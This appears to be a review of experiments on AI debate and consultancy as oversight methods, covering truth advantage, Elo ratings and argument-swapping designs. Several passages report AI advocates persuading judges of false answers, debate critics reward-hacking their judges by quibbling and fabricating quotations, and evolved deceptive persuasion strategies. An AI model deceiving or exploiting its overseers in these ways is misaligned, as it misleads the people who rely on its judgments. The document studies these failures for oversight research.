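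Among judges who read a debate and then assessed the statements debated, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which matches 38 and then 53 of 92 judges. The same model argued both sides, so it won 57.6% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 42.4% when arguing for the false one, a truth advantage of about 15 points. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while judges grew more confident.

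The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but a score of 57.6% among 92 judges isn't clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error is about 10 points. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The study is better evidence that debate corrected mistaken judges than that it beats consultancy.

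AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers then told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each subject. Its overall accuracy stayed near 50% in both set-ups, but the two groups of judges moved in different ways:

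| Belief given to the judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| Mistaken | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

After a debate, the judges stuck even more closely to the belief they had been given. After a consultancy, both groups moved towards the middle, as we'd expect if some judges followed the consultant. Overall accuracy alone doesn't distinguish judges who ignore the arguments from judges who give in too easily.

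### What persuasion rates count

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people trust an adviser that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

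Both percentages in the study's abstract measure how often people adopted a false answer. They come from a fifth conversation, in which every model argued for a false answer to a question that the participant had originally answered correctly and with great confidence. People adopted the false answer 48% of the time when the model had been consistently wrong in the four earlier conversations, compared with 38% when it had been consistently right. Nobody had told them how the model had done before, and the 10-point difference wasn't statistically significant. The percentages therefore don't show that false answers were more persuasive than true ones.

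To compare true and false answers, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't have revealed the answer and the participant initially disagreed with the adviser. Participants switched to the AI advisers' answer in 81% of these conversations when it was true and 71% when it was false. Most of the gap came from the first conversations, where the rates were 82% and 60%. In the final conversations, many of which covered questions participants felt unsure about, the rates were 81% and 78%.

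In the fourth experiment, the rates for the final conversation were:

| Adviser | Wins with the true answer | Wins with the false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than human advisers, by 13 points when arguing for true answers and 30 points when arguing for false ones. Participants were right less often after talking to GPT-5 (about 58% of the time) than after talking to a person (66%). The difference between GPT-5's truth advantage and the human advisers' could be due to chance, and comparing only two kinds of advocate can't show how truth advantage changes with skill.

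These rates aren't fully comparable because they come from two groups that may differ in what they know. Only people who started out wrong could switch to a true answer, and only people who started out right could switch to a false one.

### Judges who already know the answer

Judges' own knowledge can produce a truth advantage. In the extreme case, a judge who knows every answer and ignores the arguments gives every advocate a 100% win rate when arguing for true answers and 0% when arguing for false ones.

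Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. In 448 of the sessions, a single GPT-4o consultant argued that a claim was true or that it was false. Judges had the right answer beforehand in 61% of these. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer, which gives these win rates:

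| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge already agreed | 90% | 81% |
| Judge disagreed at first | 75% | 51% |
| All sessions | 84% | 63% |

The overall truth advantage is 21 points. But consultants who were right met a judge who already agreed with them in 62% of sessions, compared with 39% for consultants who were wrong. If both had met agreeing judges half the time, the truth advantage would be about 16 points.

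Some of those 16 points may still come from what the judges knew, because a judge who disagrees with a wrong consultant may have good reasons for it. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues estimated that a wrong adviser would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct first answer, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference to people whose first answer was wrong.

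Knowledge doesn't explain all of the truth advantage, though. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer. Without feedback on earlier answers, they switched to true answers 25% of the time and to false ones 32% of the time. Participants who could talk to the AI switched to true answers 81% of the time and to false ones 48% of the time. If knowledge were enough, the one-line messages should have produced a truth advantage too. This comparison needs repeating, however, because it is exploratory and the gap in conversations was only 6 points on the first question.

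The simplest remedy is to choose questions on which judges start near 50%, as Michael and colleagues did. When that isn't possible, experimenters can ask judges for an answer before they hear the arguments, and include a group that sees each advocate's answer without the argument. These checks are particularly important with AI judges, which may have learned the facts in training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the larger models were already 85% to 93% accurate before the debate.

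### Advocates that lie badly

An advocate can also have a large truth advantage because it argues incompetently for false answers. The clearest example is the GPT-4 consultants in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study. Judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4 therefore won 74% of the time with the correct answer and 13% with the wrong one, a truth advantage of 61 points.

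Human consultants won 40% of the time when defending the wrong answer. Judges who heard them were 74% accurate overall, which implies that the consultants won about 88% of the time with the correct answer, assuming they defended each equally often. Their truth advantage was therefore about 48 points. Humans were better advocates for the truth than GPT-4, and they quoted more than twice as much new evidence per round. GPT-4 still had a larger truth advantage because it was much worse at defending falsehoods. Michael and colleagues suggest that even when GPT-4 was honest, judges may never have been sure they hadn't missed a lie.

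People can also be bad at lying. Jones and colleagues' human advisers had answered the questions themselves before learning which answer to defend. In final conversations where they argued against their own first answer, they won 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, they won 56% and 43% of the time. Much of the human truth advantage therefore came from cases where advisers had to defend an answer they didn't believe.

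Taken together, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. Nearly half of the concessions came from a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days. The AI had to argue that the starter reached half its final size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9, and the AI conceded 54% of the time. When Jones and colleagues removed concessions from the pooled comparison, the truth advantage shrank a little and fell just short of statistical significance.

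It isn't obvious that an experimenter should remove concessions from the results. If the advocate conceded because the judge asked a question that exposed the false answer, it conceded because the truth is easier to defend. If it conceded in its opening message, as happened in about a fifth of the AI concessions, the judge didn't cause the concession. Reporting the results both with and without concessions is better than choosing one.

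This confound is less serious with newer models, at least on questions like these. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, and it won 63% of the final conversations in which it argued for a false answer. But models may still argue better for the answer they would give if asked neutrally, which is usually the true one. Almost all the evidence on truth advantage in AI advocates has this weakness.

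### When nobody knows the answer

The design requires questions with known answers, but people most want help with questions whose answers aren't known, such as the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used. For those, an experimenter has to assume that a truth advantage measured on other questions also applies.

That assumption is least reliable on questions that the model gets wrong. If an AI advocate is more persuasive when it defends its default answer, judges will benefit as long as that answer is usually true, but when the model is wrong, the same tendency would help the false answer. Jones and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their AI results whether the advantage comes from defending the truth or from defending the model's default. An experimenter could test this by including questions that have known answers but that the model answers incorrectly when asked neutrally.

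Questions with answer keys may also be unusually easy to settle. A critic can show that a computer program is wrong with one input that makes it fail, and S could settle the Pashkov question with one sentence about an invoice. There may be no such decisive evidence in a dispute over the purpose of a law or the best design for an experiment. Elasky and colleagues say they haven't shown whether their results extend to open-ended tasks like these.

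Judges can also exploit the fact that an answer key exists. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, so the judges could reason about what the author probably meant. When someone asks an AI system about their own medical treatment or business plan, no author has marked an answer as correct, so they can't reason this way.

Forecasting questions partly avoid these problems. If the advocates argue about an event that hasn't happened yet, neither they nor the judge can know the answer, but the experimenter can score the verdict later. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a single outcome is weak evidence about who had the better case. The experiment would therefore take many questions and a long time.

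## Comparing advocates of increasing strength on known answers

A truth advantage is measured for one advocate at its current strength. In the worked example, X won 90% of its debates with true answers and 50% with false ones, but we can't tell from this how more practice would change those rates. If true answers have more good evidence behind them, X might mostly get better at defending those. If X already defends true answers well and false ones clumsily, practice might mostly improve its defense of the false ones. Anyone who plans to reward AI advocates for winning needs to know which to expect. They can't find out by testing one strong advocate, so they need advocates of several strengths, each arguing for both answers to the same questions.

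### Separate ratings for each side

Win rates are hard to compare across many advocates, because they depend on which opponents each advocate met. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this. If two advocates have ratings E₁ and E₂, advocate 1 should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the differences matter, so the experimenter can set any one advocate's rating to zero and then look for the ratings that best predict the observed win rates.

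An ordinary Elo rating uses side-averaged win rates, so it requires no answer key. An experimenter who does have an answer key can give each advocate a correct rating, Eᶜ, for debates in which it has the true answer, and an incorrect rating, Eᴵ, for debates in which it has the false one. When advocate 1 has the true answer, it should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400)).

The gap between an advocate's own two ratings is its truth advantage in Elo points. In a debate between two copies of the same advocate, judge accuracy depends only on that gap. Here is a made-up example:

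| | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Judge accuracy when it debates a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | −30 | 59% |
| S | 250 | 100 | 70% |

S is 220 points stronger than W when defending true answers and 130 points stronger when defending false ones. Because the gain is larger for true answers, a judge is right more often when two copies of S debate than when two copies of W do. But if S defends the false answer and W the true one, the judge picks the true answer only 40% of the time. A truth advantage that grows with strength therefore helps the judge when the advocates are equally strong, but doesn't protect the judge when the stronger one defends the false answer.

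### The first tournament

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) began this line of experiments with *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Like Michael and colleagues, they used science fiction stories that only the advocates could read. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. In each of three rounds, both advocates wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words per argument. A program marked verbatim quotations as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those.

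Khan and colleagues made twenty advocates from four language models, mostly by best-of-N selection. The model writes N drafts of an argument, and a second model, which like the judge has no access to the story, picks the draft most likely to convince a judge. Some advocates also revised their drafts in response to criticism. Neither method used the answer key. With selection alone from 16 drafts, the weakest model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, beat its single-draft version 77% of the time. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest, going from 16 drafts to 32 made almost no difference.

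Each advocate played four opponents on 291 questions, arguing both sides of every question, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Advocates did better arguing for true answers than for false ones, and the gap was larger for advocates with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each advocate debate a copy of itself on 400 different questions. Judge accuracy rose with the advocate's rating, and the trend also appeared with two other models as judges.

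Their best-known figures come from a comparison of formats, using GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts as the advocate:

| What the judge heard | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 people who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Debate helped, but these figures cover only one advocate, so they can't show whether stronger advocates help more. To test that, Khan and colleagues had people judge two weaker advocates in a smaller experiment, with Elo ratings of 79 and −60 compared with 141 for the main one. Accuracy was lower with both, as expected, but about the same for each, although their ratings were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models find different things persuasive. The weaker advocates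 also argued about a different set of questions from the main one, which may have been harder.

### What the opponent contributes

Consultancy gave the opposite result. As Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive, the model judge became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending false answers than true ones. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for the truth and bad at arguing against it, which left more room to improve at deception.

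Part of the decline also follows from arithmetic. Suppose a consultant argues for true and false answers equally often and wins a share w of its trials, where w is at least 50%. The judge's accuracy can't be higher than 150% − w. If w is 90%, the judge is wrong in at least 40% of trials even if the consultant wins every time it has the true answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Its accuracy therefore had to be below 60%. This limit doesn't apply to debates between two copies of an advocate, because one copy has to lose however persuasive both are.

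Judges also make mistakes for different reasons when the advocate has an opponent. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of the human judges' mistakes. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the false answer, and a more skilful consultant would only hide it better. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the advocate for the true answer had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking a decisive one that a more skilful advocate might have found.

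Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when the advocate is trained. They used self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and learns to give speeches that raise the judge's confidence in its answer. The advocate was a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. The ordinary version sided with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants had any training. During training, the advocate's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions.

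When a second model was trained as a consultant, its win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but judge accuracy showed no clear trend. So with a judge less inclined to agree, stronger consultants no longer measurably reduced accuracy, though they didn't improve it either.

The accuracy gain from debate training is also modest, even though the fully trained advocate beat the version it started from 82.5% of the time. Much of what it learned therefore probably helped it argue for false answers as well as true ones. Arnesen and colleagues add that the link between skill and accuracy is ambiguous among the strongest advocates in Khan and colleagues' results. Much of the rise in accuracy there may come from very weak advocates becoming competent, which would be weak evidence of what happens when competent ones become excellent.

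To find out what an opponent contributes, Arnesen and colleagues compared four formats, averaging over all stages of training:

| Format | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two separate consultancies, one for each answer, with the judge's confidence averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants' speeches, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The consultants never saw an opposing argument, even when the judge read both sets of speeches together. Letting the judge see both cases, without any rebuttal, therefore accounted for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between consultancy and debate. The judge was also about as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates.

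The remaining two points could come from rebuttals or from the effects of training against an opponent. Training in debate nearly doubled the number of words the advocate quoted from the story. The consultant quoted 70% less by the end, though this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. The debaters' improvement also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with. Across stages of training, their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

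### Questions without a hidden story

Stories hidden from the judge suit debate unusually well, because the judge has to rely on the advocates. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate on ten public benchmarks, using GPT-4 as both judge and advocates and giving them all the same information. On nine of them, the judge did worse after a debate than when it answered the question directly. Arguments from GPT-4 advocates didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either.

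These tests compared debate with no debate, but others have compared advocates of different strengths. Arnesen and colleagues note that a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton reproduced the upward trend for reading comprehension, but not for other kinds of questions. Other researchers then repeated the test on mathematics. They generated a wrong answer, with a supporting proof, for each of 100 grade-school problems. Seven models of very different ability acted as advocates in one-round debates before four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. More persuasive advocates didn't make the judges more accurate.

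The Elo ratings may have been part of the problem. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 advocate, and the Llama 2 judge with the larger Llama 2 advocate. If judges prefer arguments that resemble their own writing, a high Elo rating partly measures resemblance, and we'd expect a weaker link with accuracy. But the judges' access to the questions probably matters more. A judge who can solve the problem may ignore the advocates, and one who can't may not be able to tell which of two proofs contains the mistake.

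In later work on programming problems and visual puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of their five pairings of advocates and judges. In those pairings, the critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could after hearing only the solution's defence, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judge's general ability didn't predict which pairings would benefit. An advocate's extra strength therefore seems to help when it includes knowledge that the judge lacks and can verify, though an advocate could win more often for many other reasons.

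### Strategies that evolve

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, made advocates stronger by changing their instructions. They started with 35 short strategies in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Advocates using these strategies debated each other about hidden stories, and each pair swapped sides and speaking order. After each tournament, a program removed the weaker half of each family and had a language model write new variants of the survivors. In a control family, it kept the worst strategies instead. They repeated this process for twenty generations.

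Strategies with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it comes from the smallest of three models and a test with ten questions. It also includes the deliberately inept strategies. If these both lose debates and confuse the judge, they could produce a strong correlation by themselves, even if strength made no difference among the competent strategies.

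Reedi and colleagues mainly compared strategies evolved to persuade the judge with strategies evolved to make the judge accurate. The latter worked in pairs, and a pair scored well if the judge reached the correct answer. Selection for persuasion usually left a smaller gap between accuracy on the training questions and accuracy on new ones. With three training questions and the smallest model, the gap was 14 percentage points smaller. With 100 questions, it was 0.6 points smaller for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but 1.6 points larger for the middle one. The two methods often reached similar accuracy on new questions, so the main benefit of selecting for persuasion was less overfitting to a handful of examples.

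In the run with 100 questions and the smallest model, logical strategies led for most of the twenty generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. An experimenter who had stopped a few generations earlier would have concluded that logical strategies win. The deceptive family began with instructions such as "You invent data". In an example from another part of the study, it evolved into long prompts telling the advocate to present itself as the leading authority and to stress how many experts agreed with it. An advocate with such a prompt may still use good evidence, so the family names don't establish how it won. But the late change in the lead shows why the cause of an advocate's strength may change as it improves.

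### Advocates that choose their own answers

In the experiments so far, the experimenter assigned each advocate an answer to defend. Newer experiments let the advocate work out its own answer first, which is closer to how people use AI systems. Without assigned true and false sides, these experiments can't produce separate Elo ratings for each. They measure whether training an advocate to convince a judge makes its answers more accurate.

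An advocate trained to win can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of finding better arguments, which is a form of reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge provides the rewards. The advocate, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition-style maths problems. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The advocate's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

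Without a critic, the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the solver's rewards kept rising because the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The peaks differ by only two points, and they come from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is. Accuracy staying high is better evidence for debate, and more useful in practice, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

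In early experiments with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50 to 150 words and penalised critics that exceeded them. They think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. With the limits in place, the critic still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a deliberately weakened judge, it also began fabricating quotations. The result is evidence about this particular balance between the players, which took some tuning to find.

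A side experiment separates the ability to recognise mistakes from the ability to persuade more directly. Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It could recognise mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. An advocate with a low win rate may therefore still be good at finding the truth.

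In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate as training went on, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge, which rejected a growing share of correct solutions. They present these as early results from a single random seed, and say they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this study, unlike theirs, could already solve most of its problems before training. We don't know whether this difference explains why the judge held up in Kenton and colleagues' study but not in this one.

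Results also differ on whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, critics that weren't trained were no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) reports that an ordinary critic was enough. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver, the critic or both could choose their most persuasive drafts.

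On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and letting the critic choose its best drafts made no measurable difference. That lack of a difference is not strong evidence against training the critic, because the main experiments covered only 28 problems and selection can't produce anything that the critic wouldn't already write in 50 attempts. On visual puzzles, the same selection of solutions raised accuracy by about 20 points without a critic. The results show that the same method of making an advocate more persuasive can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the task.

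The group also checked whether debate helped only by adding more text. It let solvers think for longer, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs.

### What makes the stronger advocate stronger

Even where judge accuracy clearly rises with Elo, we can't conclude that stronger advocates win by finding better arguments, because Khan and colleagues' advocates differed in several ways at once. The choice of language model affected their ratings most, and a better model may read the story more carefully, write more clearly and follow the quotation rules more reliably.

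The rules favour the true answer because the judge can see which quotations are verified. Khan and colleagues tested their strongest advocate with quotations alone, with arguments alone and with both. Judges were most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments, so the arguments helped the false side and the verified quotations hindered it. The researchers say that without verified quotations, an advocate with the false answer could invent another version of the story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

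Stronger advocates used more verified quotations, and weaker ones more often quoted words that weren't in the story. The truth advantage may therefore have grown with strength because stronger advocates made more use of the one kind of evidence that the judge could trust. Doing so depends partly on finding the right passage, which is part of finding better arguments, and partly on copying it exactly and putting it in the right tags. To separate the effects, an experimenter could repeat the test with quotations alone and arguments alone at every level of strength, instead of only with the strongest advocates. If the truth advantage stopped growing with strength once the quotations were removed, the trend would probably not extend to disputes where judges can't verify the evidence.

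Best-of-N selection has a similar ambiguity. Khan and colleagues give an example in which an advocate has to show that a narrator doesn't regard a character named Gorb as a hero. One draft quotes the narrator refusing to be cheated and telling Gorb goodbye. Another quotes him calling Gorb's story a con and adds that he never expresses admiration. The selecting model gave the first draft a 99.98% chance of winning and the second about 95%, so the first went into the debate. The drafts differ in both evidence and wording, and we can't tell from the scores which of these gave the first draft its advantage.

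Some evidence suggests that selection favors drafts that suit a particular judge's taste. When Khan and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4-Base, to choose the drafts, accuracy with the usual judge fell and its link with the advocates' skill weakened. If selection found the best evidence, the choice of selector should matter less. But GPT-4-Base also strongly preferred whichever answer came first, so it may just have been a poor selector. A better test would have the advocate write all N drafts around the same quotations, so that any gain from choosing among them couldn't come from finding new passages.

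### Errors that an average can hide

Judge accuracy can rise overall while judges get worse at one kind of question. Suppose 80% of the questions have a decisive sentence in the story, and the other 20% require the reader to infer the answer. As the advocates get stronger, accuracy rises from 75% to 85% on the first kind and falls from 60% to 45% on the second. Overall accuracy still rises from 72% to 77%.

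This example is invented, but the same distinction appears in real debates. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Some debates fell into both groups. The researchers did this analysis only for their strongest advocate, so we don't know whether such mistakes become more common as advocates improve.

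An average can also hide a change in the direction of the errors, as it did when judges accepted more solutions of every kind after hearing a consultant. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the solutions did not show that the judge was rejecting more of the correct ones. An experimenter who assigns the answers can guard against missing such changes by plotting the correct and incorrect ratings separately for each type of question. This takes many more trials because each rating is then based on only part of the data.

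## Swapping arguments between advocates

In the tournaments described so far, each advocate wrote up its own points, so we can't tell whether the strongest advocates won through better evidence or better writing. Argument swapping separates these by having one advocate write up the points another found. If the stronger advocate's points still win when a weaker one writes them up, the stronger advocate's writing can't explain all of their success.

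### Four versions of the same case

Suppose S and W each write a case for the same answer, for example that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat. A third party reduces each case to a plain list of points, following a written rule about what counts as a point. Each point should contain a claim, the evidence for it and a brief statement of how the evidence supports the claim.

S and W then each write up both lists, under the same word limit and without knowing who found which points. This produces four versions, which all face the same opponent. The simplest opponent is a fixed set of texts that a third advocate has written for the other answer. An opponent that could reply would answer each version differently, so the win rates would partly measure its replies. The experimenter should also flip sides, reverse the order of the texts and show each human judge only one version of a dispute.

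W has to write up its own list too, instead of submitting its original case. If only the swapped versions were written from lists, anything left out of the lists would make both advocates look better at presenting their own points.

The experimenter must also decide whether the order of the points counts as content. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether AI models can tell human from AI writing, uses the same four combinations of ideas and prose, and counts a text's organisation among its ideas. In this experiment, order counts as rhetoric, so the experimenter should shuffle each list before handing it over, keeping together points that depend on one another.

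### Content, writing and their interaction

Here is a made-up set of win rates against the fixed opponent:

| | W writes | S writes | Gain from S's writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| W's points | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| S's points | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Gain from S's points | 20 points | 25 points | |

The content effect is the average gain from replacing W's points with S's. The writing effect is the average gain from replacing W's writing with S's:

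content effect = ½ × (20 + 25) = 22.5 points

writing effect = ½ × (10 + 15) = 12.5 points

The interaction is the difference between the two gains from S's writing, 15 − 10 = 5 points. The two gains from S's points differ by the same amount, 25 − 20 = 5.

S's own version wins 35 percentage points more often than W's own version. The average effects of content and writing always add up to this gap, because each includes half of the interaction. Content's share of the gap depends on how the interaction is split. An even split attributes 22.5 of the 35 points to content, or 64%. Giving S's arguments to W and leaving W's writing alone would close 20 points of the gap, or 57%. Making S use W's arguments would lower its win rate by 25 points, or 71% of the gap.

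The interaction means that S's writing helps S's points more than it helps W's. Good writing may help strong points more than weak ones. S may also write best about points it found itself, or W may spoil S's points by writing them up badly. To test whether it matters that S found the points, the experimenter can take points from a third advocate that, like S's, win 60% of the time when W writes them up. If S's writing also raises their win rate to 75%, the gain doesn't depend on S having found the points.

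The interaction also depends on the scale. S's writing adds about 70 Elo points to W's list and 120 to S's, so here the interaction is positive in both Elo and percentage points. But if S's own version had won 69% of the time, S's writing would have added about 70 Elo points to either list, and slightly fewer percentage points to S's list than to W's. A small interaction can therefore change sign when the researcher changes the scale, particularly when some win rates are close to 0% or 100%.

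Small interactions are also hard to measure. With 100 independent trials per version, the margin of error is about 9 points for each average effect but 19 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 5 points would take about 1,400 trials per version. With fewer trials, an experimenter can still learn whether content or writing matters, but probably not whether they reinforce each other.

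### Giving a model better arguments

The closest existing test varies the content while keeping the advocate the same. In their study of split appeals, Suttle and Lillis had each advocate write one set of arguments from the facts and the legal question alone, and another after also reading a summary of the arguments from the real case. Leading lawyers had typically argued these cases, and each side had convinced at least one appeal judge, so the summaries probably included some of the best points available.

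If stronger advocates win by finding points that weaker ones miss, giving all advocates those points should narrow the gap between them. Population persuadability was lower for 14 of the 20 judge configurations when the advocates had the summaries, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

For a more direct test, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against a copy of itself. Both copies knew the facts and the legal question, but only the informed copy had read the real arguments. It won this often:

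| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate | GPT-5.1 as advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% |

The informed copy won more often in all eight pairings, but only the 68% win rate is statistically significant. The percentages correspond to about 100 trials each, so the margin of error is about 10 points, and a real but small advantage could easily be missed. If the informed copy's true win rate were 55%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result less than 20% of the time. Getting one 80% of the time would take nearly 800 trials.

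Suttle and Lillis therefore pool the results. If the real arguments made no difference, each pairing would favour the informed copy about half the time, and all eight would do so with a probability of (½)⁸, or 0.004. (This is a one-sided test. Counting a clean sweep by either copy, in line with their two-sided tests of the individual pairings, doubles the figure to 0.008.)

The calculation treats the eight results as independent, which they probably aren't. As in the main experiment, every judge seems to have seen the same trials, since the percentages imply 96 or 97 trials for every judge of GPT-4o and 102 or 103 for every judge of GPT-5.1. If the informed copy happened to get the easier side more often, it would have had an advantage with all four judges. At the extreme, if the judges always reacted alike, there would be only two independent results, and both would favour the informed copy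 a quarter of the time by chance.

Pooling the verdicts for each advocate is more informative. The informed GPT-4o won about 61% of 387 verdicts. This result is still just significant (p ≈ 0.04) if we count the four judges' verdicts on each trial as one observation, which leaves only 97. The informed GPT-5.1 won 54% of 411 verdicts, which isn't significant even if we count every verdict separately. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, although they reuse the same fifteen cases. A few cases in which the real arguments were especially useful could account for much of GPT-4o's gain, and resampling whole cases would show whether they did.

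The difference between 61% and 54% could be due to chance, though it would make sense for GPT-4o to gain more, because GPT-5.1 may find more of the good points unaided. The informed copy also had advantages besides better points. It read a summary of both sides' arguments, so it could prepare for its opponent's case, and it may have borrowed some of the summary's phrasing.

The supplied points came from lawyers, not GPT-5.1. Measuring how much GPT-5.1's own points contribute to its lead would require giving them to GPT-4o to write up. Suttle and Lillis conclude that legal content plays some role, but say they can't quantify how much it contributes relative to rhetorical form.

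### Similar style, different logic

Psychologists have come closer to holding the presentation constant. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) asked whether people change their minds because of an argument or because of the confidence of the person making it. Their first experiment used three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

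The researchers recorded earlier participants explaining their answers. For each problem they chose two explanations of the correct answer and two of the tempting wrong answer, roughly matched for length and number of clauses and connectives. They printed the explanations so nobody could hear a confident voice, and none contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

Forty-two students then answered each problem and read one of the explanations. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the correct one, and the student switched in 18 of these cases (45%). In 35 cases, a student with the correct answer read an argument for a wrong one, and nobody switched.

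Style can't easily explain such a large difference, since the arguments were similar in length and form. But the students' own knowledge may explain part of it. Those with the correct answer already understood the problem, and might have resisted even a very well-written argument for a wrong answer.

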